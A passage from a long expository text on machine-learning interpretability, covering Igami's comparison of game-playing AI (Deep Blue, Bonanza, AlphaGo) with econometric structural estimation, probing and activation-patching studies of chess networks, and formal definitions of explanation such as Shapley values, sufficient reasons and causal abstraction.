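The xs are features of the position s, such as the pieces each side has left or how well a king is protected, and the θs are their weights. A typical chess program counts 1 point for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. Deep Blue searches a fixed number of moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches, and works backwards, assuming that the opponent uses the same scores and picks the reply that is worst for Deep Blue. Suppose the replies to move A lead to scores of 3 and −1, and the replies to move B lead to 1 and 0. The program plays B, because B's worst outcome is 0 instead of −1. With a perfect value function this search would be unnecessary, since the scores would already account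 for everything that could follow.

IBM's engineers took advice from grandmasters and adjusted Deep Blue's weights by hand until the program played well enough. They used no statistics on professional games for this part. Igami calls this calibration, the economists' term for choosing parameters without estimating them. Economists usually calibrate a model to reproduce known facts about an economy, but IBM wanted strong play, so the weights don't describe how any particular player judges a position.

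Bonanza, a shogi program that Kunihito Hoki wrote in 2005, is more plausible as a model of people. Shogi positions are harder to score than chess positions, partly because players can "drop" captured pieces back onto almost any square. Hoki's scoring function uses the relative positions of three pieces at a time, which produces about 50 million parameters. That was too many to set by hand, so he used the moves professionals had made in 50,000 official games, about 5 million decisions. Because he had fewer decisions than parameters, he also had to restrict the parameters.

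Hoki looked for weights that would make Bonanza, after searching ahead, choose the moves that professionals had chosen. Rust had done much the same with Harold Zurcher's decisions about bus engines. He tried out costs, solved for the best decisions and compared them with Zurcher's actual ones. Igami concludes that Bonanza is a model of professionals such as Akira Watanabe, who beat it in 2007, in the same sense that Rust's model represents Zurcher. Igami acknowledges that Zurcher had no opponent and that his problem had no final move, but considers neither difference fundamental, because a finite game with alternating moves and random shocks also has a single solution.

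Hoki's choice of data shows that his aim differed from Rust's. He once added 50,000 unofficial online games to cover some rare positions, but dropped them when he found that amateurs' games made Bonanza play worse. An economist studying shogi players would have had no reason to exclude the weaker ones.

### AlphaGo and the two-step method

Rust's method becomes slow when there are many possible situations, because the computer has to solve the whole problem again for each trial set of parameters. In 1993 Hotz and Miller found a way to avoid this repeated solving. If people already make good decisions, the solution can be estimated from records of their choices. The economist first estimates the conditional choice probabilities directly from the records, without any theory of what people want, and then looks for the payoffs that would make those probabilities the best way to behave. The second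 step originally required inverting a matrix that grows with the number of situations. A year later Hotz, Miller, Sanders and Smith replaced the inversion with simulation.

The old ferry shows how simulation lets an economist work out the cost of an overhaul without calculating the owner's best policy. In the previous section, the owner overhauled the boat in 64.6 per cent of years, which meant that an overhaul was worth €600 more to the owner than leaving the boat alone. The economist now simulates many possible futures. Half begin with an overhaul and half without one, and in every later year the simulated owner overhauls the boat with a probability of 64.6 per cent. In the futures that begin with an overhaul, the owner pays the cost c at once and earns an extra D the following year. After that, the two sets of futures are the same on average, so the difference between them is 0.9D − c.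 If the economist knows that D is €4,000, then €3,600 − c must equal €600, so an overhaul costs €3,000.

Igami explains that the shortcut requires more data because its first step should use a very flexible formula. A rigid formula might contradict the best policy that the economist is trying to uncover, so Igami considers a deep neural network a sensible choice.

AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, begins with a network that scores every legal move in a position. The logit formula that McFadden used for travel choices then turns the scores into probabilities.

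DeepMind fitted the 4.6 million weights to moves from 160,000 games on the online server KGS. At 200 moves a game, this gives about 32 million decisions. Igami's figure of 256 million counts each position eight times, once for each way of rotating or reflecting the board, which adds no information about the players. In games kept out of training, the move the network rated most probable matched the player's move 55.7 per cent of the time, which Igami compares with 27 per cent for a simple logit. Almost 90 per cent of the players' moves were among the network's top five.

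*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper by AlphaGo's developers, reports slightly different figures. Their network reached 57.0 per cent with extra information about each position, and 55.7 per cent from the board and the previous moves alone. A simple linear policy reached 24.2 per cent. The network's flexibility can't explain the whole gap, because the linear policy could use only small patterns of stones. DeepMind had designed the linear policy for speed, and it chose a move in 2 millionths of a second, compared with 3 thousandths for the network.

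Accuracy is also an incomplete test of choice probabilities. Suppose experts in some position play move A 50 per cent of the time, B 49 per cent and C 1 per cent. A network that gives 50, 40 and 10 per cent picks the same favourite and is right equally often. But in the second step an economist would measure how much more A is worth than C by the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The difference is 3.9 units with the true ratio of 50, but only 1.6 with the network's ratio of 5. The two-step method needs accurate probabilities for moves that people rarely make, and the share of correctly predicted moves is a poor measure of that accuracy.

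DeepMind then strengthened the policy by having a copy of the network play randomly chosen earlier versions of itself and adjusting its weights to make winning more likely. The stronger network won more than 80 per cent of its games against the original. DeepMind had this network play itself, took one position from each of 30 million games, and trained a value network to predict the winner. Igami equates this procedure with the simulation estimator. He compares making the policy stronger to a counterfactual in which top players have long careers and gain much more experience.

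### Five assumptions about the players

The logit formula includes a random term for each move. In Bonanza and AlphaGo, these terms are assumed to be independent, with the same distribution for every player and game. For Zurcher, the random terms stood for circumstances that affected his costs, such as full service bays. In Go only the result counts, so Igami treats them as something that players care about only at the moment of choosing. It is hard to see what that could be other than a whim or a mistake.

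Igami lists five ways in which these models simplify human play. One is that they include every legal move among the player's options, although experts seriously consider only a few. If a player never looked at an unusual move, an economist using such a model would wrongly infer that the player thought it was bad.

The models also combine the games of players with different styles. Suppose half of all players always answer a certain opening by attacking, and the other half always defend. In the combined records, each reply has a probability of 50 per cent. Since log(0.5 / 0.5) is 0, the economist would conclude that the typical player thinks both replies are equally good, although no player thinks so. Combining games from different years causes the same problem, because opinions about moves change as players experiment and learn from computer programs.

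A fourth assumption is that both sides follow the same strategy. Real experts study their rivals and exploit their weaknesses, so they may choose a move that works well only against one opponent. In the models, that choice counts as evidence that the move is good in general.

Finally, the models leave out time pressure and the limits of human memory and calculation. Players short of time make more mistakes, and their rivals may steer the game towards difficult positions. The mistakes then depend on the position and the time left, so they are not independent random shocks. Iskhakov and colleagues recommend that structural econometricians follow machine learning researchers in questioning the assumption of unlimited rationality.

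Since Rust's study, economists have developed methods for some of these problems. For example, Arcidiacono and Miller showed in 2011 how to estimate choice probabilities when people belong to different types that the researcher can't observe. Igami proposes using such methods to build more realistic models of players, and argues that the models would also become more interpretable. He calls this "structural interpretability", meaning that people could understand a fitted function as an estimate of part of somebody's decision-making.

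The economic meaning belongs to what the network estimates, not to the network itself. AlphaGo's first policy network estimates the average professional's strategy, provided that professionals are sufficiently alike. Even "professional" may overstate the players' level, since they were high-ranked players on the KGS server, and Silver and colleagues describe KGS ranks as amateur.

### How far the comparison holds

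Igami weakened the claims about AlphaGo in the abstract of the version published in the Econometrics Journal in 2020. The 2018 abstract described the value network as "equivalent" to the simulation estimator, but in the 2020 abstract Igami calls the network's construction "analogous" to the estimator and the first policy network "reminiscent" of Hotz and Miller's first step. Igami keeps the claim that Bonanza uses Rust's method, no longer mentions structural interpretability, and says the paper will discuss the differences as well as the similarities between AI methods and structural estimation.

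The weaker wording is justified, and it would suit Bonanza too. The parameters in Rust's model are costs, from which the value function follows through the Bellman equation, whereas Bonanza's parameters are weights in the value function itself. Because the rules of the game already fix the payoff, Hoki's regression could at most estimate how professionals judge positions, not what they want. Bonanza resembles the study of tennis players in the previous section, which assumed that players want to win and estimated their beliefs.

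This matters when conditions change. Suppose the shogi authorities abolished drops. A win would still be worth 1, but capturing a piece would be much less useful, so the weights fitted to old games would no longer be right. Rust could change the price of an engine and solve his model again, whereas Hoki would have to wait until professionals had played enough games under the new rules before estimating the weights again. In Hurwicz's terms, Bonanza's value function is not structural for a change in the rules.

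Even under the existing rules, a player's moves alone may not separate judgement from planning. Suppose a chess player refuses to capture a pawn with a knight because the opponent would take the knight. A model that searches two moves ahead can explain this with the ordinary piece values, since the player would gain 1 point for the pawn and lose 3 for the knight. A model that searches only one move ahead can explain it with a penalty of more than 1 point for putting a knight on a square that an enemy piece attacks. Now suppose the enemy piece is pinned, meaning that it can't legally take the knight because it is shielding its own king. The first model predicts that the player will take the pawn, and the second predicts another refusal. Records that included such positions could distinguish between the two, but a model with 50 million parameters could have many similar ambiguities.

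AlphaGo's value network is further from human players, because it predicts the results of games between two copies of a policy much stronger than the one fitted to human moves. In a position that a player can save only by finding ten exact moves in a row, a policy that finds each move with a probability of 98 per cent will save about 82 per cent of games, while a person who finds each with a probability of 80 per cent will save about 11 per cent. A value network trained on the stronger policy's games would greatly overestimate this person's chances. It may be more accurate in ordinary positions. When Silver and colleagues tested the network on games between human experts, it predicted the winners more accurately than simulations with their fast linear policy did.

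They had first trained the network on the results of the human games, which is closer to an economist's aim. The network memorised those results, with a mean squared error of 0.19 on the training games but 0.37 on others. Consecutive positions in a game differ by one stone and share a result, so 160,000 games provide only 160,000 separate results, however many positions they contain. Training on self-play games instead gave almost equal errors, 0.226 on the training games and 0.234 on others.

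Silver and colleagues also derived a value function from the original policy, which would have matched the simulation estimator much more closely. They preferred the other value function because AlphaGo played better with it. But even the closer match would not have served the purpose of the estimator's second step, which is to find unknown payoffs. Hotz and his co-authors simulate futures to find payoffs such as the cost of the ferry overhaul, whereas DeepMind knew the payoffs and needed only the chance of winning.

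AlphaGo also relied on human games more than Igami suggests. He describes the finished program as a combination of the strengthened policy, the value network and a search through possible continuations. But according to Silver and colleagues, the search used the original policy to decide which moves to examine. The original policy worked better for this than the strengthened one, presumably because people choose a variety of promising moves while the strengthened policy concentrates on a single best move. After the search, however, the program's choice was no longer a prediction of what a human expert would do.

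AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 version, used no human games. It started with random moves and learned only by playing against itself. Igami accepts that this makes it an unlikely subject for econometrics. He sees some resemblance to a beginner learning without a teacher or textbook, though he says human learning would take a quite different form. Because the network was trained without any records of human choices, it cannot be an estimate of any player's strategy or judgement.

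In *Discussion of Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (2018), his conference comment on the 2018 paper, the econometrician Whitney Newey praises Igami's interpretation and finds it promising for economic problems with very many possible situations. He points out that methods that predict well tend to give biased estimates of the quantities economists care about, and that AlphaGo did surprisingly well without any explicit correction for this. He suggests that the way DeepMind estimated its decision rules may have made a correction implicitly. But AlphaGo's victories can't show that its estimates of human behaviour were unbiased, since the program didn't have to describe people accurately to beat them. Newey also wonders whether such methods may be "too good" to model how people behave.

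*Counterfactual Inference*, a 2018 tutorial for machine-learning researchers, discusses structural estimation alongside inverse reinforcement learning, where the reward really is unknown. It cites Igami on the connection with Bonanza.

### Looking inside the networks

Igami asks what a network's output estimates. Other researchers have studied how game-playing networks select moves. They explain the programs and do not claim to describe human players, though many of their results use concepts that humans developed.

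In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that learned chess, shogi and Go entirely from self-play. They used probes, which are simple regressions used to predict a concept from the numbers a network computes internally. The chess concepts ranged from the presence of a passed pawn (one that no enemy pawn can stop) to a full evaluation of the position. They fitted a probe for every concept at each stage of the network's calculation and at many points during training, and compared the results with those of probes given only the board position.

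Many concepts were easier to predict from the network's internal numbers than from the board, which suggests the network computes something related to them. The reconstructions were usually incomplete, so AlphaZero's version of a concept may differ from a chess player's. Many concepts appeared at about the same time, early in training, when the network's move choices were also changing rapidly. A second training run produced a very similar pattern.

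McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's value function from sets of human concepts. The result is a weighted sum like Deep Blue's, but it describes a network that wasn't built as one. Early in training, the number and type of pieces mattered most. King safety and mobility became important only later. Like any regression coefficients, the weights are hard to interpret when the inputs are correlated, and the researchers stress that their method measures correlation, not causation. A probe can find information about king safety in the network even if the network doesn't use it to choose a move.

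*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a search for ideas in AlphaZero that human players don't already have. The researchers started with patterns in the network's internal numbers instead of a list of human concepts. They kept a pattern only if they could teach it to another AI system and a mathematical comparison with human games suggested it was new. They then asked four of the world's best grandmasters to study positions illustrating these patterns, to see whether people could understand and apply them. This tests an explanation by what people learn from it, much as Doshi-Velez and Kim recommended, but four players is a very small sample. The researchers also mention that AlphaZero and the grandmasters have different objectives, since AlphaZero is trained to evaluate the current position accurately.

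Researchers have to intervene in a network to find out whether it uses a piece of information. Jenner and colleagues did this in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) with the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program similar to AlphaZero. The network takes a position and gives a probability for every legal move, without any search outside the network. They wanted to know whether it had learned to consider future moves or relied on rules of thumb about the current position, such as that attacking two pieces at once with a knight is usually good.

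Leela's network keeps a separate set of internal numbers for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can intervene on one square at a time. In a technique called activation patching, they run the network on a position and on a slightly altered copy, then transfer the internal numbers for one square from one run to the other. If the probability of the best move falls sharply, those numbers were helping to produce it. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), a later study, describes the version used as having 15 layers and about 109 million parameters.

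Jenner and colleagues found that the squares where pieces would land in certain future moves had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of its current move. This is better evidence than a probe can give, because it measures a causal effect inside the network. However, the finding applies only to certain positions, because the researchers selected puzzles that had a single best line of play and were hard to judge without thinking ahead.

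A network can also look ahead and still choose a different move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines whether look-ahead fails in what it calls forgotten puzzles, or works normally and is then overridden. It concludes that preferences the network acquired in training can override look-ahead. Finding a mechanism in a network therefore doesn't establish that the mechanism determines the move in every position.

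None of this changes Igami's interpretation of a policy network fitted to human games. The network can estimate players' choice probabilities accurately whether it looks ahead or uses rules of thumb. Even if it does look ahead, the people whose games it was trained on may not have, or may have done so differently.

Maia, a family of chess networks that Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues introduced in 2020, comes closer to what Igami wanted from models of players. They trained nine networks to imitate human moves, one for each rating level from about 1100 to 1900, using 12 million online games between players of similar strength for each. The best network matched just over half of the human moves, more than conventional chess engines did, and each network was most accurate for players near the rating it was trained on. Maia relaxes one of the five assumptions, that all players are alike, although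 players with the same rating can still have different styles.

Maia's networks are still estimates of what players do in familiar conditions. Suppose a chess federation wants to know how many more blunders its players would make with half the usual time. A researcher could measure this in games with the shorter limit, if any exist. Otherwise, forecasting it requires a model of how players divide their time and when they stop thinking about a move, and a network that estimates choice probabilities doesn't contain one.

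## Which formal definitions of an explanation have been proposed for machine learning?

Jenner and colleagues intervened in a chess network to measure how much the internal numbers for one square affected the network's choice of move. Whether a result like this explains the network depends on the definition of an explanation, and researchers have proposed several formal ones. Some concern only the model, while others also involve the data or the person receiving the explanation.

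### Statistics of a function

The broadest definition comes from Bordt and colleagues, who treat an explanation as a statistic of a function. Formally, it is a rule

F(f, D, x) → a list of k numbers

that takes a model f, a probability distribution D over its inputs and, where needed, one particular input x. A model's error rate on new cases fits this definition, as do the slope of the model at x and nearly every post-hoc explanation of a single output. So does a rule that ignores the model and always returns the number 7. Being a statistic is therefore not enough, and Bordt and colleagues add a condition. A statistic has an "interpretation" if it formalizes an intuitive concept and the relationship between the two is clear.

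A counterfactual explanation meets this condition. For a refused loan applicant x, it is the input z that minimizes

‖x − z‖ among all inputs with f(z) ≠ f(x)

where ‖x − z‖ is the distance between the two. It answers the question "What would need to change to get a different prediction?", and its limits are equally clear, since a change that helps one applicant may do nothing for another. It can also be useless, for instance if it tells the applicant to be younger. Haufe and colleagues describe a more demanding version by Karimi and others, which looks for the smallest set of real actions that would change the output. Changing jobs might raise an applicant's income but reset their years with an employer, so the calculation has to include the effects of one input on another. Karimi and others showed that in general this requires complete knowledge of the causal process behind the data, which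 observational data cannot supply.

Nobody can strictly prove that a formula captures an informal idea, but Bordt and colleagues discuss two arguments that come close. In a convergence argument, people formalize the same idea in different ways and find that their definitions are equivalent. This happened in the 1930s with the idea of computability, when Turing machines, Alonzo Church's λ-calculus and the general recursive functions turned out to cover the same functions. In an argument by derivation, someone lists the properties that any acceptable formalization must have and proves that only one candidate has them all. For example, the physicist Richard Cox argued in 1946 that anyone whose degrees of belief obey a few reasonable rules must treat them as probabilities.

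Feature attribution methods often give very different importance scores for the same model and input. Bordt and colleagues conclude that these methods can't all formalize the same concept, and that the relationship between the methods and the concept is unclear. But disagreement alone doesn't show that every method lacks an interpretation. The mean and the median also differ, and Bordt and colleagues regard both as useful and well understood. "Important" may have several meanings, in which case the developer of each method has to say which one it measures.

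### Shapley values

Shapley values have the best-known argument by derivation in explainable AI. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley asked how players should divide a joint payoff. He proved that only one rule shares out the whole payoff, treats interchangeable players alike, gives nothing to a player who never contributes, and adds up correctly when the players take part in two games. In machine learning, the players are the inputs, and the payoff is the difference between the model's output and its average output. With d inputs, the share of input i is

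φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × (E[f | x_S, xᵢ] − E[f | x_S])

The sum covers every set S of inputs other than xᵢ, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and E[f | x_S] is the expected output given only the values of the inputs in S. φᵢ is the change in the expected output when someone learns xᵢ, averaged over every order in which they could learn the inputs.

Suppose a ferry model predicts 200 passengers on any working day, 300 on a wet holiday and 500 on a sunny holiday. Half of all days are holidays and, independently, half are sunny, so the average prediction is 300. To explain the prediction of 500, we reveal that the day is a holiday and that it is sunny, in both orders. Learning that it is a holiday raises the expected prediction from 300 to 400, and learning that it is sunny then raises it to 500. In the other order, the sunshine raises it from 300 to 350 and the holiday raises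 it to 500. The holiday's share is the average of 100 and 150, which is 125. The sunshine's share is the average of 100 and 50, which is 75. The two shares add up to 200, the difference between the prediction of 500 and the average of 300.

Shapley's proof settles how to divide a payoff, but users of these scores usually want to know how the model would respond to a change. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) show that scores from any complete and linear attribution method may not tell them this. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus its average output. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of functions of single inputs, each input gets the score its own function would get alone. SHAP, the popular family of methods based on Shapley values, has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds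 up the model's slopes along a path from a baseline to the input.

With a single input, completeness alone determines the score. The line fitted to the ferry company's first-year records gives 350 passengers at €16, which is also its average output. The fare's score at €16 is therefore 0, although each extra euro raises the output by 37.5. At €20 the line gives 500, so the score is 150. Suppose a second model's output rises from 200 at €12 to 550 at €18, then falls by 25 for each further euro. It matches the line at the two fares in the records, so its score at €20 is also 150, although raising the fare at that point lowers the output.

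Bilodeau and colleagues generalize this. Imagine a user who has to decide which of two ways a model behaves near x, such as rising or falling with an input, and who sees only the scores. Call the user's lowest success rate among models of one kind the specificity, and the lowest success rate among models of the other kind the sensitivity. For any complete and linear method, and any way of reading its scores,

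specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves this limit, with 0.5 for each. To prove the theorem, Bilodeau and colleagues show that, for any behaviour near x and any score, they can construct a model with both by adjusting its outputs far from x. Two models with opposite behaviour near x can therefore have the same score.

The theorem applies only to classes of models flexible enough to include these constructions, as neural networks generally are. If the ferry model is known to be a straight line, its slope at €20 can be recovered by dividing the score by the distance from the average fare, 150/4 = 37.5. The theorem concerns the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also examined averages. For between a quarter and a half of the models in a very simple family of curves, the sign of the score disagreed with the model's true direction. They also trained ten neural networks on each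 of eight standard datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing, both at showing whether to raise or lower an input and at finding inputs to which the output was sensitive. Simpler methods based on local slopes did better on some tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat chance on images.

They propose testing the model directly. To find out whether a higher income would help an applicant, the lender can enter a higher income and run the model again. This is less elegant than a score for every input, but it answers the question. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the trial's measure of survival. The researchers could have checked this by removing each rule and repeating the calculation.

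### Association with the target

Running the model again shows how the model behaves, but not whether an input carries any information about the outcome. Haufe and colleagues therefore propose the statistical association property. An attribution method has it if

input j gets a non-zero score ⇒ xⱼ and y are statistically dependent

where y is the target that the model predicts. A suppressor, such as the fault in the kitchen scale, must get a score of zero.

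Most popular methods violate the property. Among those that do, Haufe and colleagues list Shapley values and two versions of SHAP, LIME (which imitates the model near one input with a simpler model), Integrated Gradients, plain gradients, counterfactual explanations, permutation importance and partial dependence plots. Whether Shapley values violate it may depend on how the payoff is defined. Haufe's pattern for linear models has the property under stated conditions, and so do two recent extensions to nonlinear models, PatternGAM and PatternLocal.

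The difference matters when someone audits a model for discrimination. If a hiring model gives some weight to an applicant's sex, sex may serve as evidence of how well people will do the job, or it may correct another input, such as a test on which men and women score differently for reasons unrelated to the job. An auditor can't tell which from the score for sex. The usual tests of faithfulness, in which researchers delete the highest-scoring inputs and check whether the predictions get worse, don't distinguish these cases either. Deleting a suppressor also makes predictions worse, so a method that gives it a high score passes.

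Haufe and colleagues call the property necessary for the purposes they discuss, but not sufficient. A method that gave every input a score of zero would have it. The property is also defined for one input at a time, so it rules out some inputs that matter. Suppose two people each toss a fair coin, and y is 1 if the results differ and 0 if they match. Neither coin alone is associated with y, so both must get a score of zero, although together they determine y. This is a serious restriction for scientists, because Haufe and colleagues mention discovering unknown interactions between genes as a purpose of explanation.

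The right property also depends on who the explanation is for. A developer who wants to remove unused inputs from a model needs to know that the model uses the suppressor. Haufe and colleagues accept this, and say that no single explanation could serve the developer, a regulator worried about discrimination, and a doctor worried about misleading correlations.

### Inputs that settle the output

Logic-based methods offer a guarantee about the model's output. A sufficient reason for f(x) is a set S of inputs such that

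f(z) = f(x) for every z that agrees with x on S

and no input can be dropped from S without losing this guarantee. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has at least two of three things: a steady job, low debts and savings. For an applicant with a steady job and low debts but no savings, the job and the debts are a sufficient reason, because savings could not change the decision. An applicant who has all three has three sufficient reasons, one for each pair, and nothing in the definition favours any of them.

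Sufficient reasons can be very hard to compute. With 100 yes-or-no inputs, checking by brute force whether ten of them form a sufficient reason means trying all 2⁹⁰ (about 10²⁷) combinations of the other 90. Better algorithms avoid listing every combination, but the problem remains hard in general. Pablo Barceló and colleagues proved in 2020 that finding the smallest sufficient reason is easy for a model that compares a single weighted sum with a threshold. For decision trees, which a person can follow by hand when they are small, it is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm is fast on every large case. It is thought to be harder still for neural networks with several layers.

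The definition also gives impossible inputs the same weight as common ones. If a model would reject a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience, a sufficient reason for an approval may have to include facts that rule out this applicant.

Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, make the problem easier by considering only small changes and one wrong answer at a time. Their example is a network that recognizes road signs. The class nearest to "stop" is "no passing", but mistaking a stop sign for a 60 km/h limit would be far more dangerous. They choose a set A of pixels, let these change by up to ε, and use a solver to bound the network's scores. The network is robust against the dangerous class if

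lowest score for "stop" > highest score for "60 km/h"

This provides an "even if" explanation: even if the pixels in A change by up to ε while the others stay fixed, "stop" will still score higher than "60 km/h". A sufficient reason instead fixes the inputs in its set and lets the others change.

Wang and colleagues call exact methods intractable. To find A, they instead rank the pixels by how strongly each seems to push the network towards the dangerous class, and use a binary search to decide how far down the ranking to go. With 1,024 pixels, this takes about ten calls to the solver. The guarantee for A is proved, but the ranking is a rule of thumb, so A may not contain the pixels that matter most. The proof doesn't cover a third class, a larger change or a change to any other pixel.

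### Algorithms inside a network

The definitions above concern a model's inputs and outputs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability want to describe the calculation in between. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the circuit framework, which represents a behaviour as a graph of internal components that affect one another. The survey also notes alternatives. In the 1990s, for example, researchers sorted the internal states of recurrent networks, which read a sentence one piece at a time, into a finite number of types and described how the network moved between them.

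Causal abstraction formally defines what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and someone claims that it first computes s = a + b and then s + c. To test this, they run it on 1, 2 and 3, and again on 4, 5 and 9. They then repeat the first run, but replace the internal numbers thought to hold s with those from the second run. If the claim is right, s is now 9 and the output is 9 + 3 = 12. If those numbers held b + c instead, the output would be 1 + 14 = 15. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that give the predicted output.

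A network may spread s across many neurons. Researchers therefore transform the numbers in a layer with a reversible function called an alignment map, swap some of the transformed numbers, and transform the result back. Most use linear maps because they assume that networks store information linearly, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, without such a restriction, any network can be mapped to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions, mainly that different inputs leave the network in different internal states and that a suitable internal state can produce any output. Roughly, this is because a complicated map can identify each input from the network's internal state and compute a + b itself, so the researcher credits the network with a computation that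 the map performs.

Their experiments confirm that this can happen in practice. In one task, a language model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bag to" with "Mary". Sutter and colleagues obtained 100 per cent accuracy for untrained networks with random weights. They also aligned the algorithm with small trained models that cannot do the task.

Allowing only linear maps avoids the problem, but the conclusion then depends on networks storing information linearly, and there is evidence that they don't always do so. Sutter and colleagues found that simpler maps were enough as training progressed, so the map's complexity seems to carry some information about what a network has learned. But they know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

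Even strict criteria can leave several explanations standing. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to examine every candidate explanation. They define a circuit as a part of the network that contains a path from inputs to outputs, and measure its error as

circuit error = share of inputs for which the circuit's output differs from the network's

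Méloux and colleagues studied a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of A and B is true. They found many circuits in it with zero error, and several consistent ways to interpret a given circuit. They also started with two candidate algorithms and found perfect implementations of each in several places in the network. This is possible because the same function can be computed in different ways. For instance, a network could check that A or B is true and that they are not both true, or it could check for "A without B" and "B without A" separately.

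Méloux and colleagues call this a failure of identifiability, by analogy with statistics. Economists have the same problem when two sets of goals fit a person's choices equally well, but these researchers had complete access to the network and could intervene anywhere in it. Their results come from tiny networks, and nobody could examine every circuit in a large language model. Larger networks have far more candidate explanations, so they seem unlikely to have a unique one without stricter criteria.

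One response is to accept any explanation that lets people predict or control the network, rather than require a unique one. An engineer who wants to change a behaviour may be satisfied with either of two circuits that work, but a scientist who claims that the network first computes "A or B" needs evidence against the alternative.

### Explanations that improve decisions

Jessica Hullman, Ziyang Guo and Berk Ustun define the value of an explanation by the decision it is meant to help. In *Explanations Are a Means to an End* (2025), they treat it as information, and its value as the improvement in expected payoff that it makes possible:

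value = best expected payoff with the explanation − best expected payoff without it

Suppose a model raises alerts about chest X-rays, and half of its alerts are correct. Treating a sick patient is worth 10 units, treating a healthy one is worth −6, and doing nothing is worth 0. With no further information, a doctor should treat every patient with an alert, for an average value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 2. An explanation then shows that the model based half of its alerts on the lungs and half on a hospital label in the corner of the picture. The lung alerts are correct 90 per cent of the time, and the label alerts 10 per cent. The doctor should now treat only the patients with lung alerts, for an average of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 6 = 8.4 each, or 4.2 over all alerts, so the explanation is worth 4.2 − 2 = 2.2 units per alert.

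This is the most an ideal user could gain. Hullman and her co-authors distinguish it from the gain beyond what people already achieve, and from the effect an experiment measures when real people see the explanation. If doctors treat every alert regardless of the explanation, the measured effect is zero.

Under the definition, researchers must state a decision, a payoff and a user, but the information doesn't have to be about the model. A blood test could improve the doctor's decisions just as much without explaining anything about the alerts. The value also depends on what the user can't work out alone. An ideal doctor with the model and unlimited time could calculate the explanation, so receiving it would have no value.

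*Unpacking the Black Box* (2021), by Laura Blattner, Scott Nelson and Jann Spiess, studies a case in which the person who supplies the model and the person who receives the explanation want different things. A lender chooses a complex model, and a regulator, who may for example care more than the lender about racial disparities, can take in only a limited summary of it. The regulator could insist on models simple enough to disclose in full, but the paper shows that this is inefficient if the best model is complex and the two parties' aims don't differ too much. Auditing a complex model can do better, but the result depends on what the summary covers.

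Suppose a lender's score is

10 × income + 1 × postcode

where the two inputs are unrelated and vary equally, and the regulator can see only one term. The summary that best reproduces the scores reports the income term, which accounts for 100/101, or about 99 per cent, of their variance. But if the regulator suspects that the lender uses postcodes to discriminate, it needs the other term. Blattner and her co-authors conclude that a general summary of average behaviour is usually the wrong tool, and that a regulator should target the source of the conflict. In their data on consumer loans, complex models audited this way were better for both sides than simple, fully transparent ones. A regulator must know where the conflict lies, however, and a summary aimed at the wrong place could miss it completely.

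### Definitions with an audience and a purpose

Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, define an explanation as a representation of a model in a language L, for an audience A and a purpose P. They call a model explainable if it has a representation that is accurate, uses a language the audience can understand, and achieves the purpose.

One proposed definition can be tested by drawing the model as a graph of calculations and dividing it into parts. The model passes if each part, and each combination of parts up to the whole model, has a claim about what it does and evidence that the claim is true, such as a mathematical derivation or an experiment.

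Merry and colleagues apply the test to PREDICT, a model that about a third of primary care practices in New Zealand use to estimate the risk of heart disease and stroke. It has 12 inputs and three interactions between them. Their explanation has a claim for each input, four claims about how groups of inputs combine, and one about the whole model. A regression with 10,000 inputs is harder to explain. Each coefficient is easy to explain on its own, but most people learn very little from being told that "all 10,000 effects add up". Unless the inputs fall into meaningful groups, there may be no useful account of how they combine.

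This example also shows how much depends on the audience's judgment. As Merry and colleagues admit, the 10,000-input regression meets the formal conditions. It fails only because people would learn too little from the result. Merry and colleagues also let the audience decide what counts as adequate evidence, so a model is easier to explain to a less critical audience.

Their argument against dense neural networks is weaker. A network with four inputs, two layers of 16 neurons and one output has 336 connections, which have 2³³⁶ (about 10¹⁰¹) possible subsets. Merry and colleagues conclude that finding the meaningful subsets is intractable. But people often find useful objects in enormous sets without checking every member, as chess players do with good moves. The test is also only a sufficient condition for explainability, so a network that fails it could still be explainable.

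A model can pass and still be wrong about the world, as Merry and colleagues acknowledge. The ferry line would pass easily.

*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares four earlier definitions and combines them into one intended to support technical standards for many kinds of software. It first defines an explanation as information that contributes to a target-group member's understanding of something, in a given context and for a given goal. The paper then gives the example of an ambulance driver who asks a traffic system how to cross a busy junction. Because the driver needs to know that the answer is right, the revised definition requires "provably correct" information that "measurably" contributes to understanding.

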